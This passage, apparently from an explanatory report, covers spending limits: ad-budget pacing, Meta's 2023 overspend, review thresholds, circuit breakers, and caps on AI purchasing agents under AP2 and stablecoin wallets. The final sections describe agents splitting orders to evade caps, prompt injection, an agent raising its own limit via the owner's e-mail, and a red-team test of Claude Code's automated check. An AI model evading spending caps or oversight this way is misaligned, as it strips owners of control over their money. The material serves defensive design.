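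The multiplier works less well in *first-price* auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. With an unlimited budget, *m* is zero and the formula tells the shop to bid $2 for a click worth $2, so it gains nothing by winning. Against the same rivals as before, its best bid is $1, which wins half the auctions and gains $1 on each win. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) points out that the best strategy in such auctions may be an arbitrarily complicated rule for turning values into bids, although much research still uses multipliers.

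No pacing method can reliably predict the rest of the day. Suppose the shop has $25 left at noon and clicks are fairly good value. The shop should save the money if a television program about coffee is on that evening, but if the evening is quiet, the saved money will go unspent or buy worse clicks. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) calls this the "spend-or-save dilemma". Because of it, no method can guarantee results close to those of the best single multiplier chosen with hindsight when conditions can change in any way. Researchers therefore measure pacing methods against less demanding standards, such as the best plan that spends the budget evenly. The platforms' daily allowances ease the problem, because money saved on a quiet Tuesday is still available on Saturday.

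### Late counts and who pays for them

Pacing and daily limits both depend on a count of spending that is always slightly out of date, because it has to combine results from many computers running auctions at the same time. Ads that charge per click add another delay, since someone may see an ad now and click on it ten minutes later. Suppose a shop reaches its $100 daily limit while 500 people have its ad on their screens. If 2% of them click, at $1 each, the shop spends another $10 that stopping the ad can't prevent.

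Google distinguishes the *served cost*, the cost of all the clicks or views a campaign received, from the *billed cost*, which the advertiser pays. In its example, a campaign with a $10 budget receives $23 of clicks on a busy day. The system should have stopped the ads at $20, but Google says the system in rare cases does not detect the excess right away. The advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the other $3. If a campaign with a monthly limit of $304 receives $310 of clicks, Google covers the extra $6.

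By the overshoot rule, $3 over the limit means a delay of 15 minutes for a campaign spending $12 an hour, or three minutes at $60 an hour. Google's caps on its Gemini models, described earlier, have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for the overage. The difference in who pays may come from Google's costs, since an extra ad takes up space that Google might have sold to someone else, while an AI model uses computing power on every request. The advertising rule is better for the customer, and it gives Google a reason to speed up the count, which only Google can do.

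A single click can also cost more than the whole budget. OpenAI prevents this for campaigns with fixed bids by rejecting any daily budget below the highest bid. An advertiser with a bid of $250.50 has to lower it before setting a daily budget below $250.50.

### Meta's fault of April 2023

On Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's advertising system spent many advertisers' daily budgets within a few hours, mostly while their customers were asleep. Advertisers said the worst of it came between about 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time, according to *More Than A Bug?* in the trade publication AdExchanger. Meta reported "higher variability in spend and delivery" starting at 4 a.m. Eastern, in a status notice reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023).

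The losses were large because many advertisers relied on a tight cost cap and set the daily budget far above what they expected to spend, so that the budget would not cut off a sudden success. The daily budget could be 10 to 20 times normal spending, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. When the cost caps stopped working, the only limit left was the daily budget. One advertiser who typically spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday had a daily budget of $50,000 and found at 9 a.m. that the account had spent $60,000.

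A woman who sells homemade clothes usually spent $50 to $150 on Meta ads on a Sunday. She had set a daily budget of $10,000 because influencer mentions had occasionally pushed her profitable spending above $5,000. During an overspend error one Sunday, Meta spent $12,500, according to AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*. That was 25% over her budget, the most Meta's rules then allowed. Under the present allowance of 75%, the same error could have cost her $17,500 in a day.

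Meta told Gizmodo that the problem "resulted in some miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain sales objectives, and that it had no evidence of exceeding daily budgets by more than 25%, according to *Facebook's Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*. Some advertisers had complained that Meta spent more than double their daily caps. The overspending in the two accounts that AdExchanger described in detail was consistent with Meta's figure. The affected accounts seemed to be those that had turned on a Meta option for sending people from a website to an app.

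Prices rose too, probably because so many accounts were bidding without their usual restraint. About 36% of 3,000 advertisers paid at least twice the normal price per thousand views, according to data from the analytics firm Varos in MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*. Silicon Republic reported that spending by roughly 2,300 American shops was 147% above that of a typical Sunday, according to another data firm, Triple Whale. AdExchanger estimated the total at tens of millions of dollars and later said hundreds of millions was likely, but Meta published no figure.

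A daily budget of $500 would have limited the clothes seller's loss to $625, but she would also have missed most of the sales on her best days. A limit based on both spending and sales would suit her better. Suppose her cost cap is $20 a sale, and her own program pauses the campaign if it spends $200 without a recorded sale. If sales come independently at an average of one for every $20 spent, the chance of spending $200 without a sale is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. On a day when an influencer mentions her clothes, the sales come in and the campaign keeps running. The program has to allow for sales that Meta or her website reports late. A failure in the sales tracking would also stop good ads, but losing a few hours of advertising would cost her much less than $12,500.

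### Refunds and later faults

Meta reviewed refund claims case by case, and advertisers had to show weeks of normal spending and results to prove that the disputed spending had produced nothing. Staff at six agencies said Meta had told them to expect about half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credit. Meta rejected the clothes seller's first claim within days, and she drew on a line of credit to cover the loss. Some refunds arrived from 12 May, but the amounts were inconsistent and smaller advertisers complained of delays, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*.

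Google's promise to cover spending above the limit would not have helped most of these advertisers, because Meta stayed within its own spending rules. Advertisers need a separate promise to cover money that a platform spends by mistake within the limit.

Meta's system has overspent on other occasions. After one fault, an advertiser reported receiving a credit of about $80 after losing $6,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’*. AdExchanger's *How Facebook Profits From Overspending Errors; And, Speaking Of … (Hi, Google)* says that Meta's practice is not to notify advertisers of these errors, so those who don't check their accounts may never claim a credit.

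Google had the opposite fault in May 2025, when campaigns aimed only at new customers stopped spending. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug With New Customer Acquisition Since May 15* (2025) quotes Google's confirmation. Google advised advertisers to target existing customers as well until it fixed the fault on 19 May, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads bug stalls spending for New Customer Acquisition* (2025). When ads stop, an advertiser loses the sales they would have brought and has no overspent amount to claim back.

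A budget can also fail when the advertiser counts on credits that are later withdrawn. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bait & Switch* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the consultant David Melamed complained that Google had twice offered advertising credits and then cancelled them after the advertiser had spent the money. A shop that plans to spend $2,000, of which $1,000 is credit, pays twice what it expected if Google withdraws the credit. It should set its limit as if it will have to pay the full $2,000, because the credit may not come.

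### A risk budget for untested changes

Spending can also run ahead of the evidence that it works. *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, an October 2026 column by Popov, a media executive, uses the example of a brand that gives an AI agent $200,000. The agent moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of television streaming and retail ads. The first sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours, and by then the agent has committed $48,000, almost a quarter of the budget.

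The amount spent on an untested change before its results are known can be calculated like overshoot, by multiplying the spending rate by the delay. The delay here is in counting results, which are two days behind even though the count of spending may be fully up to date. A budget caps total spending and pacing sets its rate, but neither limits how much is spent on one untested change.

Popov proposes a *risk budget*, the most an agent may commit under an unvalidated change before it produces agreed evidence or gets fresh approval. With a $12,000 risk budget, the agent in the example would stop after 12 hours and wait a day and a half for the figures, or it could spend $250 an hour and reach the limit just as the figures arrive.

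He sets three conditions. First, everyone has to agree before the first bid what will count as evidence, and the agent's own confidence does not count. Second, the waiting time has to suit the product, since 48 hours is too short to judge a campaign for a car or a mortgage, and the agent has to pause if the evidence is late. Third, the agent must not be rewarded for reaching the limit or be able to raise it, and moving money to another channel or a second agent must not reset the count. In the terms of the card rules, the key has to be the change being tested, because an agent with a separate $12,000 limit on each of four channels could still commit $48,000 to the same untested change.

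The main drawback is weaker evidence. The error in a test usually shrinks with the square root of its size, so a $12,000 test has about twice the error of a $48,000 one. If the change raises sales by 10%, the larger test might detect it while the smaller one leaves the brand unsure. A risk budget set too low could block good changes indefinitely, especially for products that take months to sell. Popov's figures are illustrative, and he reports no trial of the idea.

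Popov separates the risk budget from a guarantee, which pays the advertiser if results fall short. TikTok, for example, gives some advertisers credits when their return falls below 90% of the daily target, but not for a day on which they pause the campaign. This penalizes advertisers for stopping a campaign that is going badly. A guarantee moves the loss to someone else without reducing it, so Popov would keep the risk budget even when a seller offers a guarantee. He also notes that a company paid a share of the spending earns less each time its agent pauses, which is a good reason for the advertiser to hold the limit itself.

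The clothes seller had turned on the app option at Meta's suggestion. A $300 risk budget for it might have saved her about $12,000, but only if the fault had occurred while she was still testing the option and the limit had run outside the Meta system that failed.

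## Choosing a threshold and restarting after a stop

Popov's $12,000 risk budget and the clothes seller's $300 budget are round numbers chosen for illustration. An owner can calculate a threshold by estimating how often a request is wrong and how much it costs to stop a correct one.

### A threshold for one request

Suppose the shop's program proposes an order of size *x*, and *p* is the chance that the order is an error. If the owner lets such orders through, she loses *px* on average. If she stops them for review, the errors cost her nothing, but each good order costs her *c* in time and delay, or (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Stopping is cheaper when

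$$px > (1-p)c, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{(1-p)c}{p}.$$

If a review costs $5, the threshold is $4,995 when one order in 1,000 is wrong and $495 when one in 100 is wrong. The owner may not know which rate is right. Even if one order in 100 is wrong, 200 orders in a row will all be good 13% of the time, so a few months of clean records are only weak evidence that the rate is lower.

The general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is older. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stated it for programs that sort cases into classes, and *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) applies it to card payments. The later paper counts the review cost for every stop, because the bank has to contact the customer even when the payment is fraudulent, so the threshold becomes *c*/*p*,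 which is exactly $5,000 or $500 here. In its example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and a review costs €10. Letting the payment through costs €100 on average, so the bank should stop it, although it is probably legitimate.

The formula needs accurate probabilities. A fraud score that ranks payments correctly but doubles every probability would in effect halve the threshold, and the bank would review many payments that were not worth reviewing.

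### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the owner recovers nothing from a wrong order. If suppliers take back wrong goods and refund 80% of the price, an error costs a fifth as much, and the $4,995 threshold rises to $24,975.

It also assumes that a review catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, each review prevents half as much loss, so the threshold doubles to $9,990. It is usually better to improve the review, or to refuse the largest orders outright, than to review fewer orders because reviewers miss errors.

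The chance of an error may also depend on size. Someone who types an extra zero makes an order ten times too large, so large orders are more likely to be mistakes. If 0.1% of orders up to $1,000 are wrong but 1% of larger ones are, the owner should review every order above $1,000. But a thief who knows the threshold stays just below it.

The consequences of stopping a good request can vary widely. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner, because the two interact. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, against 13.5% under the usual practice, according to Penn Medicine. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because there were delays in giving four patients a drug they needed, though none came to harm. Most stops delayed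 a doctor by only a few moments, so an average would have hidden those four cases. A blocking limit needs a quick way to override it in an emergency.

### Why a running total has to stand beside it

The shop's $100 limit is reasonable, even though under this formula it makes sense only if about one order in 21 is wrong, because a program that sends one wrong order may send hundreds. If it sends a $100 order every minute and the owner checks every four hours, it can spend $24,000 between checks. A $1,000 limit on total daily spending caps that amount whatever the size of the orders.

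Judging by size alone also misses small early signs. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that methods that consider only a payment's value can easily overlook the first frauds on a stolen card.

Repetition is itself evidence of a fault. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the program is stuck. A stuck program always repeats its last order, while a working one does so one time in 20. Each repeat multiplies the odds of a fault by 20, and the threshold falls accordingly:

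| Identical repeats in a row | Chance that the program is stuck | Threshold with a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | $4,995 |
| 1 | 2% | $250 |
| 2 | 29% | $12.49 |
| 3 | 89% | $0.62 |

The first two identical $100 orders go through, and the third is sent to the owner. FIA's limit on identical trades is based on the same reasoning.

### Two tiers

A soft limit for medium-sized orders and a hard limit for very large ones can cost less than either alone. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and refusing a good order costs $50, because the owner has to place it by hand the next day. The average costs are:

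| Order | Allow | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | **$2.00** | $5.35 | $49.50 |
| $2,000 | $20.00 | **$8.95** | $49.50 |
| $30,000 | $300.00 | $64.95 | **$49.50** |

Choosing the cheapest option for each order brings the total to $60.45. The lowest total is $75.90 with review alone and $71.50 with refusal alone. Under these assumptions, the owner should review orders between $619 and $22,275 and refuse larger ones. Refusal is cheaper than review for the largest orders only because reviewers miss some errors.

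Hospitals use a similar division, and a doctor can sometimes get past a hard stop by consulting an expert such as a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. One hospital laboratory required doctors to phone before it would run a duplicate of any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the rule avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, according to *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*. That figure doesn't account for the time doctors spent on the phone. The paper considers an easy-to-use design more sustainable than a deliberately awkward one.

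Grading alerts by severity has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that single-site studies had shown it to be feasible. Randomized trials of alerts in general support only those that interrupt the user, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*.

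### How many reviews people can do well

The share of errors that a reviewer catches falls as requests pile up, though the formula treats it as fixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. If that rate holds, three extra reminders cut it by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

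Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced. The number and quality of reminders seem to matter more than the amount of work. The study is observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have received less useful ones.

Anthropic found an even weaker result among users of Claude Code, its AI agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. It hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check, and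 the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. Still, the drop during sessions fits the clinic study's finding that people give requests less attention as the number of requests grows.

A lower threshold can therefore save less money. Suppose the shop's wrong orders above $500 come to $4,000 a month, and those between $100 and $500 come to $900. A manager who reviews only the larger orders and catches 80% of the errors saves $3,200. If a $100 threshold brings ten times as many reviews and the manager's catch rate drops to 50%, the manager saves $2,450.

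Counting overrides does not measure this problem. Studies have found that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, but *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message. It recommends tracking the reasons for overrides, response times and how often an alert leads to action. Similarly, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but most of those requests are probably safe.

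### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes outdated, as the Dow's 250-point limit did. An adaptive threshold follows recent behavior, so it suits a growing business, but it can also adjust to a fault and fail to stop it.

Suppose the shop's program may spend each day up to 20% more than its daily average over the past seven days. A fault raises its spending by 2% a day, starting from $400. Each day's spending is only about 8% above the average, so the check never triggers, and after 90 days the program is spending $2,377 a day. A fixed limit of $1,000 would stop it on day 47. The adaptive check would eventually stop the program only if the fault raised spending by more than about 4.8% a day.

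*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found the same kind of sharp boundary in four simulated control tasks, including walking robots. As a gradual drift grew stronger, the detection rate for three types of detector jumped from about 0% to about 100% within a narrow range. Changing a detector's settings moved the boundary but did not remove it. An owner who tightens the 20% threshold to 10% can catch slower growth but will also get more false alarms, and some growth will always be too slow to detect.

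The remedy is to put a fixed limit above the adaptive one. The shop's adaptive limit could follow the seven-day average up to $1,000 a day, a cap that only the owner could change. The average could also leave out days she has not checked, so that unexamined spending would not raise the limit.

Google caps spending on its Gemini models according to the customer's payment history. A new paying account has a cap of $250. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more after $1,000 and 30 days, according to Google's *Billing*. Stephen and Babar explain that the upgrades are automatic. This is a sensible way for Google to protect itself against customers who do not pay, but it protects customers much less, because having paid $1,000 does not show that a customer can afford $100,000.

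The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes a user who had expected his caps to stop any bill above $250. A cap can also fail by being too strict. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a developer complained that the account was still capped at $250 after nearly $2,000 in total spending. The cap had cut off a live application until the next billing cycle, and the developer could not raise it. Both customers needed a cap that they could set themselves, within a maximum set by Google.

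### Raising a limit

People loosen limits that annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. About 48% had rules that Anthropic considered broad enough to allow practically anything. So the person a limit interrupts should not be the only one who decides how strict it is. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set the default for everyone. Its automated check also never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

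An exception should cover one action and then expire. If the shop needs a $5,000 coffee machine, a one-time approval adds $4,000 to that day's possible spending. If the owner raises the daily limit to $5,000 instead and forgets to lower it for 30 days, the shop could spend as much as $120,000 more over that time.

Raising a limit should be harder than lowering it, because a mistaken cut delays some orders, while a mistaken increase can lose as much money as the new limit allows. Any employee might be allowed to lower a limit at once, but an increase should require a written reason and approval from a second person who is not waiting for the order. The program should be able to request an increase but never to approve one.

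### Restarting

A halted stock reopens through an auction, but a company that has stopped its own program has to decide for itself whether the cause is gone.

Software engineers have a standard method for this, also called a circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularized in his book *Release It*. It protects a program that depends on another computer, such as a supplier's ordering system. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes three states, named after an electrical circuit:

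| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open it |
| Open | The breaker rejects all of them at once | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A trial request goes through | Success closes the breaker, failure opens it again |

In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a half-open breaker lets through a limited number of trial requests and reopens if any of them fails. The wait before the trial gives someone time to fix the fault, and limiting the requests keeps a recovering system from receiving the full load at once.

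In its simplest version, the breaker opens after five failures in a row. It would never open for a supplier's system that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once, but a breaker that opens at a set failure rate, such as 50%, would. *Circuit Breaker* also suggests different thresholds for different errors, for example ten for slow responses and three for failed connections.

For spending, it is hard to decide what counts as a successful trial, because a supplier will accept a wrong order as readily as a right one. All of Knight's four million trades went through. So the shop has to judge the trial by an independent check, such as a stock count showing whether it needs the item.

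The way of restarting also decides how much a continuing fault can cost. Suppose the shop's breaker opens after $200 of spending in ten minutes, and a fault spends $50 a minute. The program can restart after a fixed 15 minutes, or wait for the owner, who starts work at 7 a.m., or send a trial order of at most $20 after five minutes and double the wait after each failure. Assume that the stock count shows at once whether a trial order was wrong:

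| Restart | Spending if the fault lasts 24 hours | Delay after a false alarm at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| After 15 minutes | $15,200 | 15 minutes |
| By the owner | $200 | 4 hours |
| After a successful $20 trial | $360 | 5 minutes |

A timed pause works well when the cause is outside the program and will probably pass, such as an overloaded website or a rush of frightened sellers. It doesn't fix a fault in the program. The trial method is the best compromise here, but if nobody can check the trial order quickly, the owner should release the program by hand. She can also combine the two methods by requiring her own approval after three failed trials. Similarly, when Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

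If the program queued orders during the stop, it may send them all at once when it resumes, including some for goods that the owner has since bought elsewhere. The program should discard or recheck old orders, and a velocity check should apply to the rest. Resetting the spending count is also risky. If the program stops at its $1,000 daily limit and the owner resets the count to zero to let one more $80 order through, the program can spend another $1,000. She should approve that one order without resetting the count.

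*Circuit Breaker* also recommends that staff be able to open or reset the breaker by hand and that the system log every change of state. If a breaker opens every Monday morning, either a fault is recurring or the threshold is wrong, and staff will see the pattern only in the log.

### Testing limits

A hard limit on a single order is easy to test. If the limit is $100, an order for $100.00 should pass and one for $100.01 should fail. The owner should then simulate faults and theft by splitting an order into four, sending the same order from two devices, and switching off the price database to see whether the program blocks orders. She should repeat the tests after every software change, which Knight failed to do.

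Reviews and fraud scores need a different test, because they can catch some errors and miss others. Anthropic's method of planting known errors measures the share caught, and it is safe if approving a planted request has no effect. But the sample has to be large enough. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Testers should also withhold some errors from the people who adjust the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated check with invented harmful actions and showed Anthropic the ones that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

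A limit can also fail by stopping things it was never meant to stop. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes hospital alerts with this fault. One was supposed to remind staff to check a patient's home medicines at admission, but it also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Before a new limit takes effect, its owner can look for such mistakes by running it on the past year's orders and counting the good ones it would have stopped.

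## Spending caps on AI agents

The shop's reordering program follows rules that its owner wrote, so she can predict nearly everything it might do. Suppose she replaces it with an AI agent, a language model that chooses and makes purchases for her. She tells it to keep the shop stocked, and it reads suppliers' websites, compares offers, fills in order forms and pays. The model's provider also charges for every request, and some of the data services the agent uses charge for each call.

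A conventional program stops when it meets a limit, but an agent working toward a goal may look for a way around it, such as splitting the order. An agent also reads text written by strangers, who may plant instructions in it, an attack called *prompt injection*. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which sets out a way for agents to prove what they may buy, assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. On that assumption, a cap has to hold even when someone has misled the model.

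### Four places for a cap

An AI agent's owner can set a $100 order limit in the agent's instructions, in the program around the model, on the card or wallet the agent pays with, or on the agent's account with a seller.

| Where the cap sits | What it covers | When it acts | Who applies it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Anything the owner can put into words | While the model is choosing | The model | Spending outside its own task |
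| Program around the model | Amount, supplier, number of actions | Before a request goes out | Owner or the agent's developer | Payments that bypass the program |
| Card or wallet | Amount, payee, running total | When the agent tries to pay | Card issuer or wallet company | What is in the basket, other cards |
| Seller's or provider's account | Use of that account | Before or during the service | Seller or provider | Spending anywhere else |

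An instruction such as "never spend more than $100 on an order" is not a hard limit, because it works only if the agent follows it. The agent also has only its own record of the task, so it can't count other spending, such as $400 of coffee its owner bought by phone that morning. But instructions can cover preferences that can't be written as a number, such as buying the same roast as last time if it still looks fresh. An agent that has been told its limit should also waste less time on orders that will fail.

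To make a payment, the model writes a request, such as "pay the coffee supplier $85", and ordinary software carries it out. That software can reject any amount above $100, whatever the model writes, and it can add up spending across several cards, which no single issuer can do. But it checks only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also controls a web browser with a saved card number, it can pay on a seller's website without triggering the check.

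A spending cap on a payment card applies however the agent uses the card. The issuer usually knows the payee and the amount but not the items, so it approves a $95 supermarket purchase whether the agent bought coffee or gift cards.

A seller knows exactly what the agent bought from it, but not what the agent bought elsewhere. If the agent has accounts with five data services and a $200 monthly cap on each, it can spend $1,000 a month without exceeding any cap. A seller also earns less when a cap takes effect, so it is unlikely to choose a strict one.

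### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both how much an agent may spend and what it may buy, while a card limit covers only the amount. Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

Version 0.2 uses two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, while a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay and goes to the firms that handle the money. If the customer will be away, she signs an *open* mandate of each kind, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy. The agent later signs a *closed* mandate of each kind for a particular basket and price. A customer who is present can sign the closed mandates herself.

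AP2's sample files authorize an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers for up to $200. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, for one pair of this model from one named seller. It also drafts an open payment mandate, for at most $200 to the same seller and only for that checkout.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the drafts to the customer. She confirms, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and in the sample they expire after an hour.
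3. The customer leaves. The agent finds the sneakers, and the seller sends it a signed checkout with the item and the total, $199.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a *hash* of the seller's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the checkout, the hash no longer matches.
5. The agent sends both stages of the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which checks them and returns a payment token for this purchase.
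6. The agent sends the token and both stages of the checkout mandate to the seller. The seller checks them and asks its payment processor to take the money. The seller and the processor then send signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even at a firm that uses AI agents for other work. The checks divide as follows:

| Who checks | What it checks | What would fail |
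|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Signatures, price range, payee, any total budget | A total of $209 with shipping |
| Seller | Signatures, permitted sellers, items, whether the basket has changed | A different model, or an extra pair of socks |
| Seller's payment processor | Whether the token belongs to this checkout | A token from another purchase |

The $200 ceiling is in the payment mandate, so the seller does not see it while setting the price. That helps the customer, because a seller who knew the ceiling could charge $200. But AP2 lets one firm act as both seller and payment processor, and such a firm may learn the ceiling afterward and remember it for the customer's next purchase.

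The item rule requires an exact match. In another of AP2's examples, a customer wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both the red and the blue shoes fails, and so does one without the socks. The agent can't split the request between two baskets either. Allowing split orders would require a new rule to prevent duplicate orders.

### When something does not match

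If shipping brings the total to $209, the credential provider must return a signed receipt with an error code, and the agent gets no token. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four error codes. The first rejects a mandate that fails verification, such as one with a bad signature, and the second rejects a purchase the mandate does not permit. Both rejections are final. The third, "unresolved constraint", covers a condition the checker does not recognize or cannot confirm. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that the seller or credential provider can use this code to ask the customer to return and approve the purchase herself. The fourth means the firm does not accept mandates for this purchase, so the customer may have to buy in the ordinary way.

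The $209 total seems to require a final refusal, because the checker can tell that it is too high. But the definitions are loose enough that a firm might return "unresolved constraint" instead, which would turn the hard limit into a soft one. The customer might prefer that for a $9 difference, but she would then have to read each request carefully, and people do this less well as requests pile up.

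AP2 lets anyone define a new kind of constraint, such as a latest delivery date. A firm whose software does not recognize a constraint must treat it as failed. If the software skipped unknown constraints instead, a misled agent could evade them by shopping at firms with outdated software.

### Using a mandate more than once

The price range limits only one payment, so a misled agent could try to use the same open mandate for ten pairs of sneakers, at a total cost of $1,990. AP2 therefore forbids the agent from signing a second closed mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2 suggests enforcing this with ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to, so the customer may have no other protection if that code fails.

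For repeated purchases, the customer can add a recurrence rule and a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives examples of one payment a month, at most 12 times, and a budget of $1,000. Whoever checks the budget has to add each new payment to the earlier ones and refuse any that would exceed the budget. That works if one firm handles all the payments. If the mandate permits two cards from different wallets, and each wallet counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $2,000.

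The AP2 documents are also inconsistent about units, which could produce a wrong limit. They define the top of the price range as a whole number of cents, so $200 is 20000. But a short example gives it as 100.50, evidently in dollars, and the example budget is 1000.00. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another reads that as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a correct number into a field that used a different unit.

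### What changed from the first version

The first version of AP2 had three mandates, according to its earlier overview. An intent mandate recorded the conditions for a purchase made in the customer's absence. A cart mandate recorded her approval of a particular basket when she was present. The payment mandate showed the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, to help them judge the payment.

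Version 0.2 turns the intent and cart mandates into the open and closed stages of the checkout mandate. It also gives the payment mandate its own open stage, with limits on price, payee and total spending. This is an improvement because the firm that releases the money can now enforce the price ceiling itself.

In February 2026, while the first version was still current, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay proposed extra runtime checks in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. The checks were meant to address *replay*, in which someone reuses a valid mandate, and mandates that are not tied firmly enough to their intended transactions. Version 0.2 addresses the second problem with hashes and agent keys. Its protection against replay is weaker, because the rule against overlapping mandates still relies partly on the agent's own software.

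Signed mandates and receipts also leave evidence of what each party saw, which matters in deciding who pays for a wrong purchase. Under a related standard for online shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the checkout mandate contains the seller's full signed checkout, so the buyer-side signature also covers the seller's.

### Caps in an agent's wallet

AP2 works only with sellers and payment firms that have adopted it, whereas a cap in the agent's own wallet does not depend on the seller. Several companies provide agents with wallets that hold *stablecoins*, digital tokens that follow the value of a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase describes caps per transaction and per session for its *Agentic Wallets*. Coinbase's own systems hold the private keys that authorize payments and never show them to the model, so a misled model can't reveal them.

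A cap per transaction does little to limit spending through many tiny payments. Coinbase's wallets support x402, a standard that lets software pay for each request to a service, and Coinbase reports more than 50 million x402 transactions. If a stuck agent makes 20 requests a second at one cent each, it spends $720 an hour, and every payment passes a $5 cap per transaction. A $50 session cap stops it after about four minutes. But if the agent can start a new session with another $50 after each stop, the session cap does not limit the day's total.

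Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets owners set spending limits but requires them to set all four: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. If the caps are $50, $200, $500 and $1,500, a fault that spends the full daily allowance each day reaches the weekly cap on the third day. Owners who set no limits get a default cap of 100 USDC a month.

To change a limit, the owner enters a code that Circle sends by e-mail. This is a good safeguard only if the agent can't read that mailbox. An agent that also answers the owner's e-mail may be able to raise its own limit.

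Circle's limits cover only requests that go through Circle, but tokens on a blockchain can also move in other ways. A wallet can *approve* another program to withdraw tokens later, up to a set amount. Circle counts that full amount against the limits when the agent submits the approval. But a program the wallet approved before the owner set the limits can still withdraw its approved amount without any check by Circle.

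When an owner gives an agent a list of permitted programs, Circle checks which program the agent calls but not which program it approves to withdraw money. If the owner lists USDC's own program so that the agent can trade, the agent can approve anyone to withdraw USDC unless another rule restricts the recipients. The limits don't work on test networks, so the owner has to test them with small amounts of real money.

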